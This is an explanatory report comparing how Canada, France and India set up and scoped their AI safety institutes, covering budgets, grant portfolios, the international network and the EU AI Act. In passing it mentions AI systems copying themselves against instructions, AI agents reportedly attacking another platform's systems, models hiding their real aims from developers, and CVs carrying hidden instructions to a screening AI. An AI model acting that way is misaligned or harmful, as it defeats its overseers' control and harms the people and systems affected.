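# Mandates of the Canadian, French and Indian AI safety institutes

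## What AI safety institutes do and how these three came to exist

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies and tests AI systems for risk, usually without the power to regulate. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Canada launched the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute on 12 November 2024. India's government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025, and France announced INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, a day later. Their mandates differ. Canada's covers both AI-enabled fraud and impersonation and systems that people can no longer oversee. France assigned existing agencies to evaluate AI across the whole range that European law covers, and India focused first on Indian data, languages and social conditions.

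### Research, testing and guidance

AI safety institutes mostly do research, test models and give guidance. Their research can include grants to university scientists as well as work by their own staff, and their guidance can range from a checklist for companies to a draft technical standard.

A tester begins with the claim or decision that the test should inform, such as whether a chatbot gives usable help to someone breaking into a computer network. The tester then picks a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) or writes new tasks, and decides how much effort to put into getting the model to perform well. To find the most a model can do, testers rewrite the prompts and adjust the settings to improve its performance. To find out what ordinary users will get, they leave the model much as the company released it. The same model can score very differently under the two approaches,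 so testers have to report which one they used. Staff then check the transcripts for faults in the test and publish the results with an estimate of the uncertainty. Institutes from ten jurisdictions agreed on most of these principles in connection with a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the British institute, AISI. They did not agree on how to test a whole AI system, meaning the model together with the software and tools around it.

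An institute normally cannot order a company to hand over a model or block a release, so it depends on companies to give it access voluntarily. The Canadian institute has a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister responsible for AI. The European Union is the exception, since its AI Office enforces parts of the AI Act.

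India considered the European precedent and slowly decided against it. Participants in a government consultation agreed that the Indian institute should not have regulatory powers like those of the AI Office, according to Mondaq's *India's AI Safety Institute*. In December 2024, the member of parliament Derek O'Brien asked whether the government saw the institute as an adviser and not a regulator. The minister's written reply, in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), mentions the consultation and covers graphics processors, fellowships and data labs, but does not answer the question. In November 2025, a ministry-appointed committee recommended in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) that the institute research, test and advise, while sector regulators keep their enforcement powers.

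### From Bletchley to the Network

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments there signed a declaration on the dangers of the most capable models, and the companies present committed to independent testing of their latest ones. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, the UK launched its AI Safety Institute to coordinate research and build the capacity for this testing inside government. The institute is now called the AI Security Institute. The United States placed its institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that specializes in measurement.

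Other governments, including Japan, Singapore, the EU and Canada, copied the idea quickly enough that observers spoke of a "Bletchley effect". Canada promised an institute some months before it opened one. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to launch a network of such bodies.

India attended the Seoul summit but did not join that agreement, and opinion in India was divided on whether to create an institute. In a second study, the Carnegie Endowment (September 2024) reported that some Indian experts and decision-makers thought an institute could be a bridge between the global North and South. Others, in industry and government, were unsure that India needed one. They asked whether it would become another regulatory bureaucracy and what it could add in a field where several ministries already had their own views. Some wondered whether India was considering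 the idea only because the West wanted it to. The government announced the institute four months later.

The Network itself began work in San Francisco in November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (it has since changed its name). The Canadian institute had opened only days before. On paper the three newcomers look like this:

| Institute | Launch date | Host body | Legal form |
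|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian institute | 12 November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department | Office within the department |
| INESIA | 31 January 2025 | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, jointly with the Directorate General for Enterprise | None of its own; a grouping of four existing public bodies |
| Indian institute | 30 January 2025 (announcement) | IndiaAI Mission, under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Part of a government programme; formal constitution still to come in October 2026 |

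France's INESIA brings together the national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI), the computer science institute Inria, the metrology and testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a state office with expertise in digital regulation. The arrangement creates no new legal structure, according to Campus France, the agency that promotes French higher education abroad. The two host bodies in the table lead the group (LNE, 2025).

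India's arrangement is even looser. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes an institute that the IndiaAI Mission will "incubate" on a hub-and-spoke model, in which a small central office assigns work to outside universities, companies and agencies. In May 2025 IndiaAI invited partners to apply, and each partner it selected was to open an institute "cell" on its own premises to do its share of the work.

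It is unclear whether the Indian institute fully exists. In the foreword to the 2025 guidelines, the ministry's top civil servant wrote that the Mission had already established it. Three months later, PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), from the government's press office, listed it among new institutions that the committee had recommended establishing. Hindustan Times' opinion column *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) appeared on 1 October 2026, twenty months after the institute was announced. Six days later, Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, spoke of adding projects once the institute had been formally constituted, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). The Mission already has 13 projects in its programme for safe and trusted AI, but it lacks the settled body that is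 supposed to direct them.

Canada and France belong to the Network, but India does not. The UK government's December 2025 press release announcing its appointment as coordinator, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Canada's industry department lists the same ten. France has been a member from the start, which was ten weeks before it had an institute.

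India has had chances to join the Network. The drafting committee wanted the Indian institute to represent the country there, and the members arranged to meet at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Yet the British AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published after the Network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul, again lists the same ten members, without India. The Indian institute's lack of a legal form cannot fully explain its absence, because INESIA has none either.

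Members of the Network share methods and take part in joint exercises in which several institutes run the same tests on the same models. They also gain some influence over what counts as good testing. NIST (2026) stated that the American centre would use the Network's discussions to advocate for US interests.

### Present harm and frontier risk

Much of the disagreement about what an institute should do concerns two kinds of danger. Present harm is damage that AI systems in use already cause, such as fraud, sexual deepfakes or discrimination. The Indian government's press office notes, for example, that AI-generated deepfakes disproportionately target women. Frontier risk is severe harm that could be caused or enabled by frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. For example, a model could help somebody develop a biological weapon, a danger that Canada's industry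 department cites in its summary of the Bletchley Declaration.

Some dangers fit both descriptions. The same Canadian summary lists disinformation alongside bioweapons as a misuse of frontier AI, although people were already spreading AI-made falsehoods in 2023. An official who wants to work on countering fake videos can therefore present that work as frontier safety, sometimes accurately.

The terms synthetic content, deepfake and language bias also recur in the mandates. Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that AI has made or altered. It can be harmless, as a chatbot's product description usually is. A deepfake is synthetic content that falsely shows a real person saying or doing something, such as a cloned voice of a company director asking for a bank transfer. Language bias is worse or less safe behaviour by a model towards speakers of some languages or dialects than towards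 others. For instance, a model might misread a regional dialect, which is a present harm, or refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language, which could be a frontier risk, depending on the request.

Few institutes have enough money to work on all of this. Canada gave its institute 50 million dollars for five years, to cover both research grants and government projects. The Network's members have acknowledged that evaluators have limited money, people and time, but have not settled what should come first.

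But the two kinds of work have little in common. To study deepfakes, an institute needs specialists in image and audio forensics, a large collection of real and forged recordings, and preferably contact with the courts and police who deal with forgeries. To test whether a model could help with a biological weapon, it needs biologists, computing power and, ideally, access to the model before release. It also needs to keep some information secret. The Canadian institute has argued that evaluators should disclose as much as they can about their methods but withhold sensitive datasets on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards.

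INESIA has published advice on this problem, and AISI summarises it. Evaluators should first settle which decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. They should then run light tests and go deeper only where those find something. This advice is sensible for choosing among tests but less helpful for choosing a mandate, because somebody still has to settle whose decisions matter most. A judge deciding whether to admit a recording and a minister deciding how to respond to a powerful new foreign model need quite different evidence, and a small institute may be able to serve only one of them well.

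### Four places to read a mandate

A government shows what it wants from an institute through the founding text, the budget, the projects it funds and its later statements, and these are not always consistent with each other.

An institute's founding text can list many risks without necessarily showing which ones it will prioritize. The Canadian AI Safety Institute names synthetic content and systems that hinder human oversight in the same sentence, without indicating which should get more attention. India's mandate, as described in the 2025 call for partners, is also open to interpretation. Most of it concerns Indian tools, frameworks and training, but the last item is preparing the country for "next-generation AI systems", which could include a good deal of frontier testing.

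An institute's budget limits how much of the list it can attempt. The budget is a better guide to capacity when the institute pays for its own staff than when it borrows them. INESIA can call on four established agencies, so its own funding may understate what it can do.

Projects are usually the best evidence of what an institute does, as long as it is clear who chose them. Canada runs two streams. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a research funder, manages grants for work that scientists lead, and the National Research Council carries out projects that the government directs. A deepfake project in the government's stream is stronger evidence of official priorities than one in the scientists' stream, where the topic may owe more to whoever applied. In India, the institute did not choose the first eight projects, on subjects such as bias and privacy, because the IndiaAI Mission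 had selected them before the minister announced the institute. They still show what the government cared about in 2024.

Later statements matter because governments change their positions, or at least their emphasis. The Indian announcement of January 2025 focused on Indian datasets and the country's social and linguistic diversity. In October 2026, Shrivastava instead cited Mythos, a restricted frontier model from the American company Anthropic, and attacks by OpenAI's AI agents on the systems of Hugging Face, another AI platform, as evidence of a dire need for regulation and guardrails. This shows a shift in one Indian official's public concerns, but not yet in the institute's work. Where statements and projects conflict, the projects deserve more weight.

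Canada, India and France all had the British and American institutes as models. All three had sent representatives to Seoul, and they announced their institutes within 80 days of one another, but they chose very different work for the institutes to do.

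## Canada's choice: synthetic content and human oversight in one mandate

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's mandate covers the risks from both synthetic content, including its use for impersonation and fraud, and AI systems that "may be dangerous or hinder human oversight". This wording dates from the institute's launch. DataGuidance, a regulatory news service, summarised it in November 2024, and it was still on the institute's website in July 2026.

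The text leaves room for interpretation. "Dangerous" could describe a poorly tested warehouse robot or a model that helps someone build a weapon. Both families of risk are only examples, because the government wrote that the risks "include" them, and the institute has since funded work on bias and privacy too. The text is clearer that governments should benefit first, by becoming able to understand the risks of advanced AI and act on them.

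At the launch, ministers talked mostly about misuse. In the Government of Canada's announcement, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), they cited disinformation campaigns, cybersecurity breaches and election interference. The announcement mentions frontier models only in a supporting statement by Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that the British government commissioned.

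### The argument for joining them

The government's main argument was about trust in AI. "If you want people to adopt it, they need to have trust," said François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, in CTV News' *Federal government launching research institute for AI safety*. He added that without adoption, the country would squander the technology's potential. On this view, present and distant dangers both matter because either can discourage adoption. A pensioner who loses money to a cloned voice has a reason to avoid AI, and so does a hospital manager who has read that developers cannot reliably control it.

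Later survey evidence fits this argument. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (June 2026) reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity and that Canada ranks 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems. An institute would have to work on both loss of control and deepfakes to offer much to the people who fear for humanity and the victims of fraud.

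Synthetic content and human oversight are also technically linked. The same general-purpose models can produce convincing fakes and raise the worry about control, so researchers who learn how such a model works can apply that knowledge to both problems. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reports a more direct link described by Nicolas Papernot, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-directs the institute's grant programme. Developers will train new models partly on material that older models made. Papernot warned that doing this repeatedly could leave models unstable under attack, or keep them from learning how varied the real world is. Synthetic content would then threaten the reliability of future models as well as help fraudsters.

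Canada also already had scientists working on ways to detect AI-generated disinformation, on the safe use of AI in health care and on privacy, as Brooks (2024) wrote in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* for the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). Others, including Bengio, worked on making powerful models safe. A broad mandate let a small institute draw on all of them. It also gave Canada a topic to lead on internationally. Canadian officials co-led the discussion of synthetic content when the Network first met in San Francisco, and Canada now runs that research with Australia.

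The trust argument is weaker as a guide to spending. It can justify almost any project that might reassure the public, so it does not help anyone choose between them. A good test should also sometimes make people trust a product less. Papernot's version of the aim, that the public should have an appropriate perception of AI, was better because it allows for unfavourable findings.

### Who gets the money

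The institute is small and spread across three organizations. An office in the industry department oversees the research agenda and deals with international partners. CIFAR runs the institute's grants under a contribution agreement, which is a federal grant with conditions. The National Research Council's projects serve official priorities such as cybersecurity and joint tests with other countries' institutes.

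The government's launch announcement did not break down the five-year budget of C$50 million, but CIFAR put its own share at C$27 million the same day. Hemmadi (2024), in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute*, reported the same figure for The Logic, a Canadian business news site, and Davidson (2026), in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, repeated it for CIFAR fourteen months later. Slightly more than half of the original money goes to a programme in which scientists propose the projects, leaving about C$23 million for the office and the National Research Council.

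CIFAR spends its share on research projects and on helping Canada's three national AI institutes, Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and Vector in Toronto, hire scientists who work on safety. Papernot directs the programme with Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal. They also sit on the eleven-member council that guides it. Most of the other members come from the three institutes and the National Research Council. The directors took their first topics from Bengio's report and ruled out research on the environmental effects of AI, such as its energy use, to save money for safety research.

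The budget is very small compared with what AI companies spend. Régis called the gap a challenge and saw no easy solution. Papernot's partial solution was to make developers bear more of the cost of testing. He argued that, with the right cryptographic methods, developers would have to pay for checking that a system has a particular property, instead of the regulator and the public.

### Early doubts about the remit and the structure

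On the day the institute launched, the government was still deciding which risks to test for and whether to ask for access to models before their release, a senior official told Hemmadi.

A month later, da Mota and Cass-Beggs (2024), in *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch*, asked whether the institute would put the most severe risks first. Both work at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and they wanted the institute to concentrate on catastrophes that countries can prevent only by working together. Before the launch, Melika Carroll of the AI company Cohere had argued for a different focus, which the mandate also allowed. She told Hemmadi that testing takes start-ups time and money, so they were more likely to take part if the institute tested for things their customers care about, such as privacy, security and bias.

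The people who run the grants were clearer than the government about which risks to address first. Elissa Strome, who directs the national AI strategy at CIFAR, said at the launch that bias and AI-generated disinformation needed urgent work but that the institute "can't ignore" existential risks. In February 2025, Papernot and Régis said that their programme would start with known and emerging risks, ahead of the longer-term possibility that a far more intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival. That order applied only to CIFAR's part of the institute. CIFAR still describes the programme as covering both short-term and long-term risks of frontier systems.

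The think tank's researchers had also asked for work on governance, such as who should decide whether a company may develop a system with dangerous capabilities. CIFAR partly met this request in October 2025 with a call for proposals, *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety*, which invited researchers in the social sciences and humanities to lead projects on the social, ethical and governance aspects of AI safety.

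Independence was a separate concern, raised before the institute existed. When the government first announced the funding, Cass-Beggs (2024) put scientific independence first in a list of design principles in *A Welcome Voice for Canada on the Future of AI*. He also wanted a separate government body to turn the institute's research into policy. The government instead ran the institute from an office in the industry department, which also promotes Canadian AI companies.

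Strome defended this arrangement in BetaKit's *CIFAR leader expects CAISI to help inform AI policy in Canada*, arguing that the institute has to work with other countries and that this takes policy and diplomatic expertise and leadership from within the government. The government's other answer was to give the larger share of the money to CIFAR, which describes its programme as independently led and generally makes the research public.

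This is a reasonable answer for the grants. It is less convincing for tests of commercial models, because joint testing belongs to the government's own stream and a company or a minister might dislike the results. The same department wants Canadian AI developers to succeed and has an agreement with one of them, Cohere. Nobody has shown that these ties have influenced a result, but the question would not arise for an office outside the department.

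### Sorting the projects

CIFAR's part of the portfolio is fairly easy to examine because it describes each grant publicly. In its first round, in June 2025, CIFAR awarded ten one-year Catalyst Grants of C$100,000 each, according to Brooks's *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (2025). It had expected to fund six at most, according to Hemmadi's *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech’s risks* (2025).

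In November 2025 CIFAR added two Solution Networks, larger teams that each receive C$700,000 over two years. One works on synthetic content in the courts and the other on bias against speakers of Nigerian Pidgin (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*). Together with the earlier round, these awards make up the C$2.4 million that CIFAR reported awarding in 2025.

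CIFAR funded two more rounds of projects in early 2026. One supports four projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, as part of an international effort that the British institute leads (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The other supports eight projects that approach safety through the social sciences and humanities (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*).

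Sorted by the two families in the mandate, the 24 projects divide roughly like this, though several could go in more than one column:

| Round | Projects | Funding | Synthetic content, misinformation and persuasion | Dangerous or hard-to-oversee systems | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst Grants, June 2025 | 10 | C$1 million | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Solution Networks, November 2025 | 2 | C$1.4 million | 1 | 0 | 1 |
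| Alignment projects, February 2026 | 4 | C$660,000 for the first year | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Catalyst Projects, March 2026 | 8 | More than C$1 million | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 24 | More than C$4 million | 7 | 13 | 4 |

The projects on synthetic content and misinformation vary widely. Matthew Taylor of the University of Alberta and Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina are building CIPHER, a tool that combines AI with human experts to detect foreign interference, and plan to give it to civil society groups around the world. Mijung Park of the University of British Columbia studies the type of model behind many image generators. She is looking for efficient ways to remove problematic items from the training data so that a model does not produce sexual images or repeat private details such as social security numbers. Semra Sevi and Can Mekik of the University of Toronto will survey a national sample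 of voters several times to find out whether a chatbot becomes more persuasive as people keep talking to it.

Most of the projects in the table's oversight column concern systems that act with some independence. Sheila McIlraith in Toronto wants to extract formal rules from documents such as a training manual and use them to constrain AI agents. Her colleague Alán Aspuru-Guzik is designing safeguards for autonomous chemistry laboratories, including a recorder modelled on an aircraft's black box. Bengio's project aims to train AI to find the hidden reasons behind what people say, and eventually to produce a guardrail that monitors AI agents. In the alignment round, Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is trying to estimate the rates of failures too rare for ordinary testing to catch.

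The count of 13 to 7 overstates the programme's focus on frontier risk. Several of the 13 projects deal with products people already use, such as coding assistants. CIFAR does not describe any of the 24 projects as testing whether a model could help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, though such tests are central to the work of the British and American institutes. Project titles can also mislead. A 2026 project by Michael Inzlicht of the University of Toronto has "deceptive alignment" in its title, a term safety researchers usually use for a model that hides its real aims from its developers. It studies whether a chatbot's show of empathy leads people to trust it too much in health care, and the table lists it under "Other".

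Funding was divided more evenly than the number of projects suggests. Excluding the March 2026 round, for which CIFAR announced only a total, work on oversight received C$1.36 million, work on synthetic content and misinformation C$1 million, and the dialect project C$700,000. The courtroom network alone received as much money as seven Catalyst Grants combined.

The programme also does more than award grants. Davidson's review of 2025 includes a Vector Institute study of the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading AI models, and a studio at Mila that works on the risks of companion chatbots for vulnerable users. The Vector study is the closest work in CIFAR's stream to the testing that other institutes do, although testing reliability is very different from testing for bioweapons risks.

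The 13 government-directed projects are harder to classify. In a 2025 briefing note for the minister, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada gave only examples: deepfake detection, safe robotic automation, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and benchmarks and evaluations for AI models. The first is about synthetic content, the next two are about systems that act on their own, and the last could apply to either. But the examples show that officials chose to work on both. Some of these projects may never become public, since da Mota and Cass-Beggs expected the government-directed stream to include classified work.

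### Two briefing notes

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada prepares notes to help its minister answer questions in Parliament. Its November 2024 note on the institute listed the key research areas as model risk assessment, evaluation frameworks and "ethical governance of synthetic content". The later version is dated September 2025, but officials must have updated it afterwards, because it covers the Solution Networks of that November. It omits synthetic content and lists risk assessment and evaluation frameworks, technical ways of reducing risks, and the design of safer AI systems.

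A smaller edit to the note suggests the same shift. In 2024, officials called the "safety and ethical deployment" of powerful AI a global priority, and in 2025 they changed the phrase to "safety and secure deployment". By then the note had a new reader, Evan Solomon, who had taken over the file as Canada's first minister of AI.

The rest of the 2025 note shows that deepfakes remained part of the institute's work rather than giving way to frontier risk. It lists deepfake detection first among its examples of government projects, and it also describes the courtroom network and Canada's joint leadership of the Network's work on synthetic content. The Network published a research agenda on synthetic content in July 2025. The institute's website kept its original wording throughout.

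More likely, officials changed how they sort the work. The 2024 list mixes two methods with one subject, while the 2025 list contains only methods, any of which a researcher can apply to a fake recording or an AI agent. Timing may also have played a part. The department dated the first note four days after the San Francisco meeting, where Canada had co-led the session on synthetic content, so the subject was fresh.

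The edit still shows how the government prefers to present the institute, and others now describe it similarly. In July 2026 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, listed the institute's core activities as evaluating advanced models, developing test methods and coordinating with other countries.

### From a regulation bill to an adoption strategy

The institute began as one part of a larger plan. Champagne first raised the idea at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and the Liberal government funded it in the April 2024 budget, which also included C$2 billion for computing capacity, 40 times the institute's funding. The government was also trying to pass the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a 2022 bill that would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems. When it launched the institute to study AI risks, it presented the bill and a voluntary code of conduct for companies as the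 other parts of its approach.

By then the bill had stalled in a parliamentary committee. Bengio had urged the committee to get a law in place immediately, even an imperfect one, and to cover systems that could help design cyberattacks and weapons or copy themselves against instructions. In January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament, which ended the session and killed the bill. The institute's mandate stayed the same, but the government no longer had a general AI law in progress that could use its findings.

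Mark Carney's government, elected in April 2025, put more weight on adoption. It planned to stress AI's economic potential when it hosted the G7 summit that June, according to iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* (2025). A month after his appointment, Solomon was declining to answer reporters' questions about what his job involved, and it was unclear how he would balance safety against industrial policy. Régis admitted the wider shift from safety to adoption worried her. In his statement on the first grants, Solomon said the government was building a more productive economy and helping Canada lead the G7 in "growth, trust and innovation".

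Solomon's 30-day public consultation in autumn 2025 drew more than 11,000 submissions. On 4 June 2026 the government published the resulting strategy, AI for All, which aims to raise the share of Canadian businesses using AI from about 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034. Safety is the first of its six pillars, supported by the argument Champagne made at the institute's launch that people will not adopt a technology they think could harm them.

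The strategy gives the institute another C$50 million, which matches its original budget and is about 2 percent of the strategy's spending. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending* lists this among several top-ups for existing programmes. The institute is to use the money to track emerging risks, advance technical research and conduct transparent evaluations of AI models. The Prime Minister of Canada's announcement mentions only the evaluations, which suggests a role closer to that of the British and American institutes. The strategy does not specify which dangers the institute should test for, a question the official also left open on launch day in 2024.

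The government has also found other ways to deal with deepfakes. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it no longer plans a single AI law and will instead legislate on particular problems, including deepfakes and surveillance pricing (using personal data to set what each customer pays). A bill from December 2025, the Protecting Victims Act, would ban distributing sexual deepfakes without the subject's consent. The strategy also promises work on watermarks, which mark content as AI-made, and a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products. As they take effect, these measures may give the institute less reason to work on synthetic content itself, or they may give it more, because courts and police will need reliable ways to show that a recording is fake.

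Solomon shifted his emphasis towards international safety work in the autumn of 2026. In September he said he had talked to his foreign counterparts about setting up an organization to tackle AI safety, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). On 13 October, during a visit to London, he renewed Canada's partnership with the United Kingdom on AI security, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026).

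## France's choice: evaluating all regulated AI through existing agencies

Canada opened a new office for its institute, while France relied on agencies it already had. Because INESIA, the French institute, has no legal personality, it cannot employ staff, sign contracts or own computers in its own name, and it depends on its members to do the work.

### Two supervisors and four members

The two bodies that steer INESIA have different interests. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) works for the prime minister and coordinates security policy across ministries. The Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE) deals with industry within the economy ministry, so it has an interest in French companies building and selling AI.

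ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency, is part of the SGDSN and knows how attackers get into computer systems. Its goal is for AI to help defenders more than attackers, according to ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*. It has also published security advice for generative AI systems. At the Paris summit in February 2025, less than two weeks after INESIA's launch, it presented a guide to the cyber risks of AI. ANSSI listed 19 foreign partners and five French institutions as co-signatories. The five included Inria, LNE and PEReN, the other three members of INESIA.

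Inria, the computer science institute, contributes researchers and university contacts to INESIA. It has coordinated the research part of France's national AI strategy since 2018. LNE, the metrology and testing laboratory, has the most experience in evaluating AI. It has specialized in measuring AI for more than 15 years and says it has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of language, image-processing and robotics systems.

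PEReN gives French regulators technical help with digital platforms. It has already worked with Inria on RegalIA, a project begun in 2020 that builds tools to find out how the algorithms of companies such as Amazon, Booking.com and Airbnb set prices and rank offers. That experience is useful to an AI regulator because it may also have to judge a system from its behaviour.

This membership suits some dangers better than others. ANSSI can assess whether a model helps hackers, but no member specializes in biological weapons.

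INESIA's three official missions are to evaluate the reliability and performance of AI models, secure advanced models, and support regulation. In Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), Fabien Le Voyer, who directs Inria's AI programme, says INESIA will consolidate a research programme that Inria leads, help the regulator apply the EU's AI Act, and test and compare AI systems. He says it will also create benchmarks where no suitable ones exist, for example in French.

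Le Voyer's list has no separate item for securing advanced models, the official mission closest to frontier risk. He expected INESIA to take part in the Network's joint tests of advanced systems, but he presented these as France's contribution to an international effort. Most of the work he described was for the domestic regulator and French science.

### The argument from the AI Act

Le Voyer said that INESIA's "major difference" from the other institutes in the Network was that it works inside a regulatory framework. The AI Act places duties on many kinds of system, most of which are neither generative nor especially advanced. Companies will have to show that they meet these duties, and regulators will have to check. Both need ways to measure qualities such as robustness, because a law can only name them. Le Voyer concluded that INESIA should supply "metrics, methodologies, and evaluation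 protocols" for all the obligations in Articles 8 to 15.

His colleague Karteek Alahari, Inria's deputy scientific director for AI, said that new models appear every month and that researchers must be able to evaluate their risks and limits before they can explain to companies or the public how to use them, or whether to use them at all. He thought a public research institute could do this as a neutral party.

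The Act's division of enforcement also supports the French choice, although neither man mentioned it. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which include all frontier models. National authorities supervise most systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. If INESIA had tested only frontier models, it would mainly have helped officials in Brussels, and French regulators would have had to find test methods elsewhere.

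The argument also fits INESIA's advice that evaluators first settle what decision a test will inform. Under the Act, that decision is usually clear. A company has to decide whether its product is ready for sale, and an authority has to decide whether to accept the company's evidence.

The EU AI Act does not rank the systems it covers by how urgently they need study. A tool that sorts job applications and one that helps control a power grid can both be high-risk, and Articles 8 to 15 apply to both. "All regulated AI" therefore defines INESIA's scope but not its priorities. That scope is also odd for a body co-led by the SGDSN, because the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. INESIA's mission to secure advanced models can include work on those systems, but Le Voyer's legal argument does not cover them.

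### A recruitment tool under Articles 8 to 15

Articles 8 to 15 set out the requirements a high-risk system must meet before a company sells it. A tool that filters job applications or scores candidates is high-risk. The table summarizes each article and gives an example of what it could mean for the developer of such a tool.

| Article | Requirement | Example for a recruitment tool |
|---|---|---|
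| 8 | Meet the other requirements in light of the system's purpose and the state of the art | Judge the tool by how well it sorts applicants, whatever else its language model can do |
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life | Look for ways it could wrongly exclude people, and look again after each update |
| 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine it for bias | Check who appears in the past applications that trained the tool |
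| 11 | Prepare technical documentation before sale | Describe the design, the data and the tests |
| 12 | Make the system record events automatically | Keep logs that help an investigator trace a rejection |
| 13 | Give the buyer clear instructions, including the system's limits | Tell employers about the jobs or applicants for which it works less well |
| 14 | Allow effective human oversight | Let a recruiter understand, ignore or reverse a ranking |
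| 15 | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Measure errors, and resist applicants who hide instructions to the AI in a CV |

None of INESIA's three missions mentions bias or discrimination, but anyone who tests a recruitment tool against these articles will soon have to deal with both. Suppose a developer tests its tool on 1,000 old applications, 800 from men and 200 from women, and compares the results with the judgements of experienced recruiters. The results match in 900 cases, so the developer can advertise an accuracy of 90 percent. A tester then separates the results by sex and finds that they match for 744 of the men (93 percent) but only 156 of the women (78 percent). The 90 percent figure is correct, but the lower accuracy for women has little effect on it because the test set contains so few of their applications.

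Several articles apply to this result. Article 15 is the reason for measuring accuracy. Article 10 requires the developer to check whether the training data under-represented women or reflected the prejudices of earlier recruiters, and to correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover performance for particular groups where appropriate. If the tool continues to learn from its own selections, Article 15 also requires developers to guard against feedback loops in which biased results become new training data.

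INESIA can therefore work on a present harm while describing the work as reliability testing or support for regulation. This helps in practice because a developer who might dispute an accusation of discrimination has less room to dispute an error rate. But the Act does not set an acceptable gap between men and women, so someone still has to judge whether 15 percentage points is too much, however well the gap is measured.

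INESIA would not normally approve the tool either, because the Act lets developers of recruitment systems assess their own compliance. A company could use the institute's methods for that assessment, and an authority could use them to check companies that had been careless.

### The delay to December 2027

European lawmakers have since postponed these duties. Under the original Act, the rules for recruitment tools and other listed high-risk uses applied from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay that would depend on when technical standards were ready. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026 that instead set a fixed date of 2 December 2027, according to a presentation by the French banking and insurance supervisor, ACPR (2026).

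The delay weakens the case for INESIA's broad scope in the short term. Until the rules apply, a company that sells a recruitment tool has less reason to ask for a way to prove its accuracy, and authorities have no breaches of them to investigate. Meanwhile, the Act's duties for general-purpose models, which include the most capable models, have applied since August 2025, so the delay affects the part of the law that covers the work that sets INESIA apart.

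The extra 16 months also help INESIA. Inria launched its evaluation research programme in September 2026, seven weeks after the original deadline, and its scientists now have more than a year to produce useful results before companies must comply. The postponement changes the order in which INESIA's methods will be needed but doesn't remove the duties.

ACPR notes that the May agreement also dealt with the conditions for using sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. These conditions affect which biases a tester can find, because applicants often state their sex on a CV but rarely their ethnic origin, religion or health. Without this information, a developer cannot easily calculate separate error rates as in the example above, yet European law restricts collecting it in order to protect the same people the testing is meant to protect.

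### Three years of proposals

The idea of a French evaluation body predates the Bletchley summit. Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank with a broadly pro-business outlook, made recommendations along these lines in April 2023. After the United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore had announced institutes, it judged that France was now behind. Its *Pour une autorité française de l'IA* proposed a French AI authority that would mainly evaluate the performance and risks of state-of-the-art AI, and would also help AI companies manage their risks. As a first step, the think tank wanted an evaluation centre in 2024.

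This proposal was closer to the British model than INESIA is, because it started from the most advanced technology. It was also based on the assumption that safety work and support for companies belong together, as is the final design.

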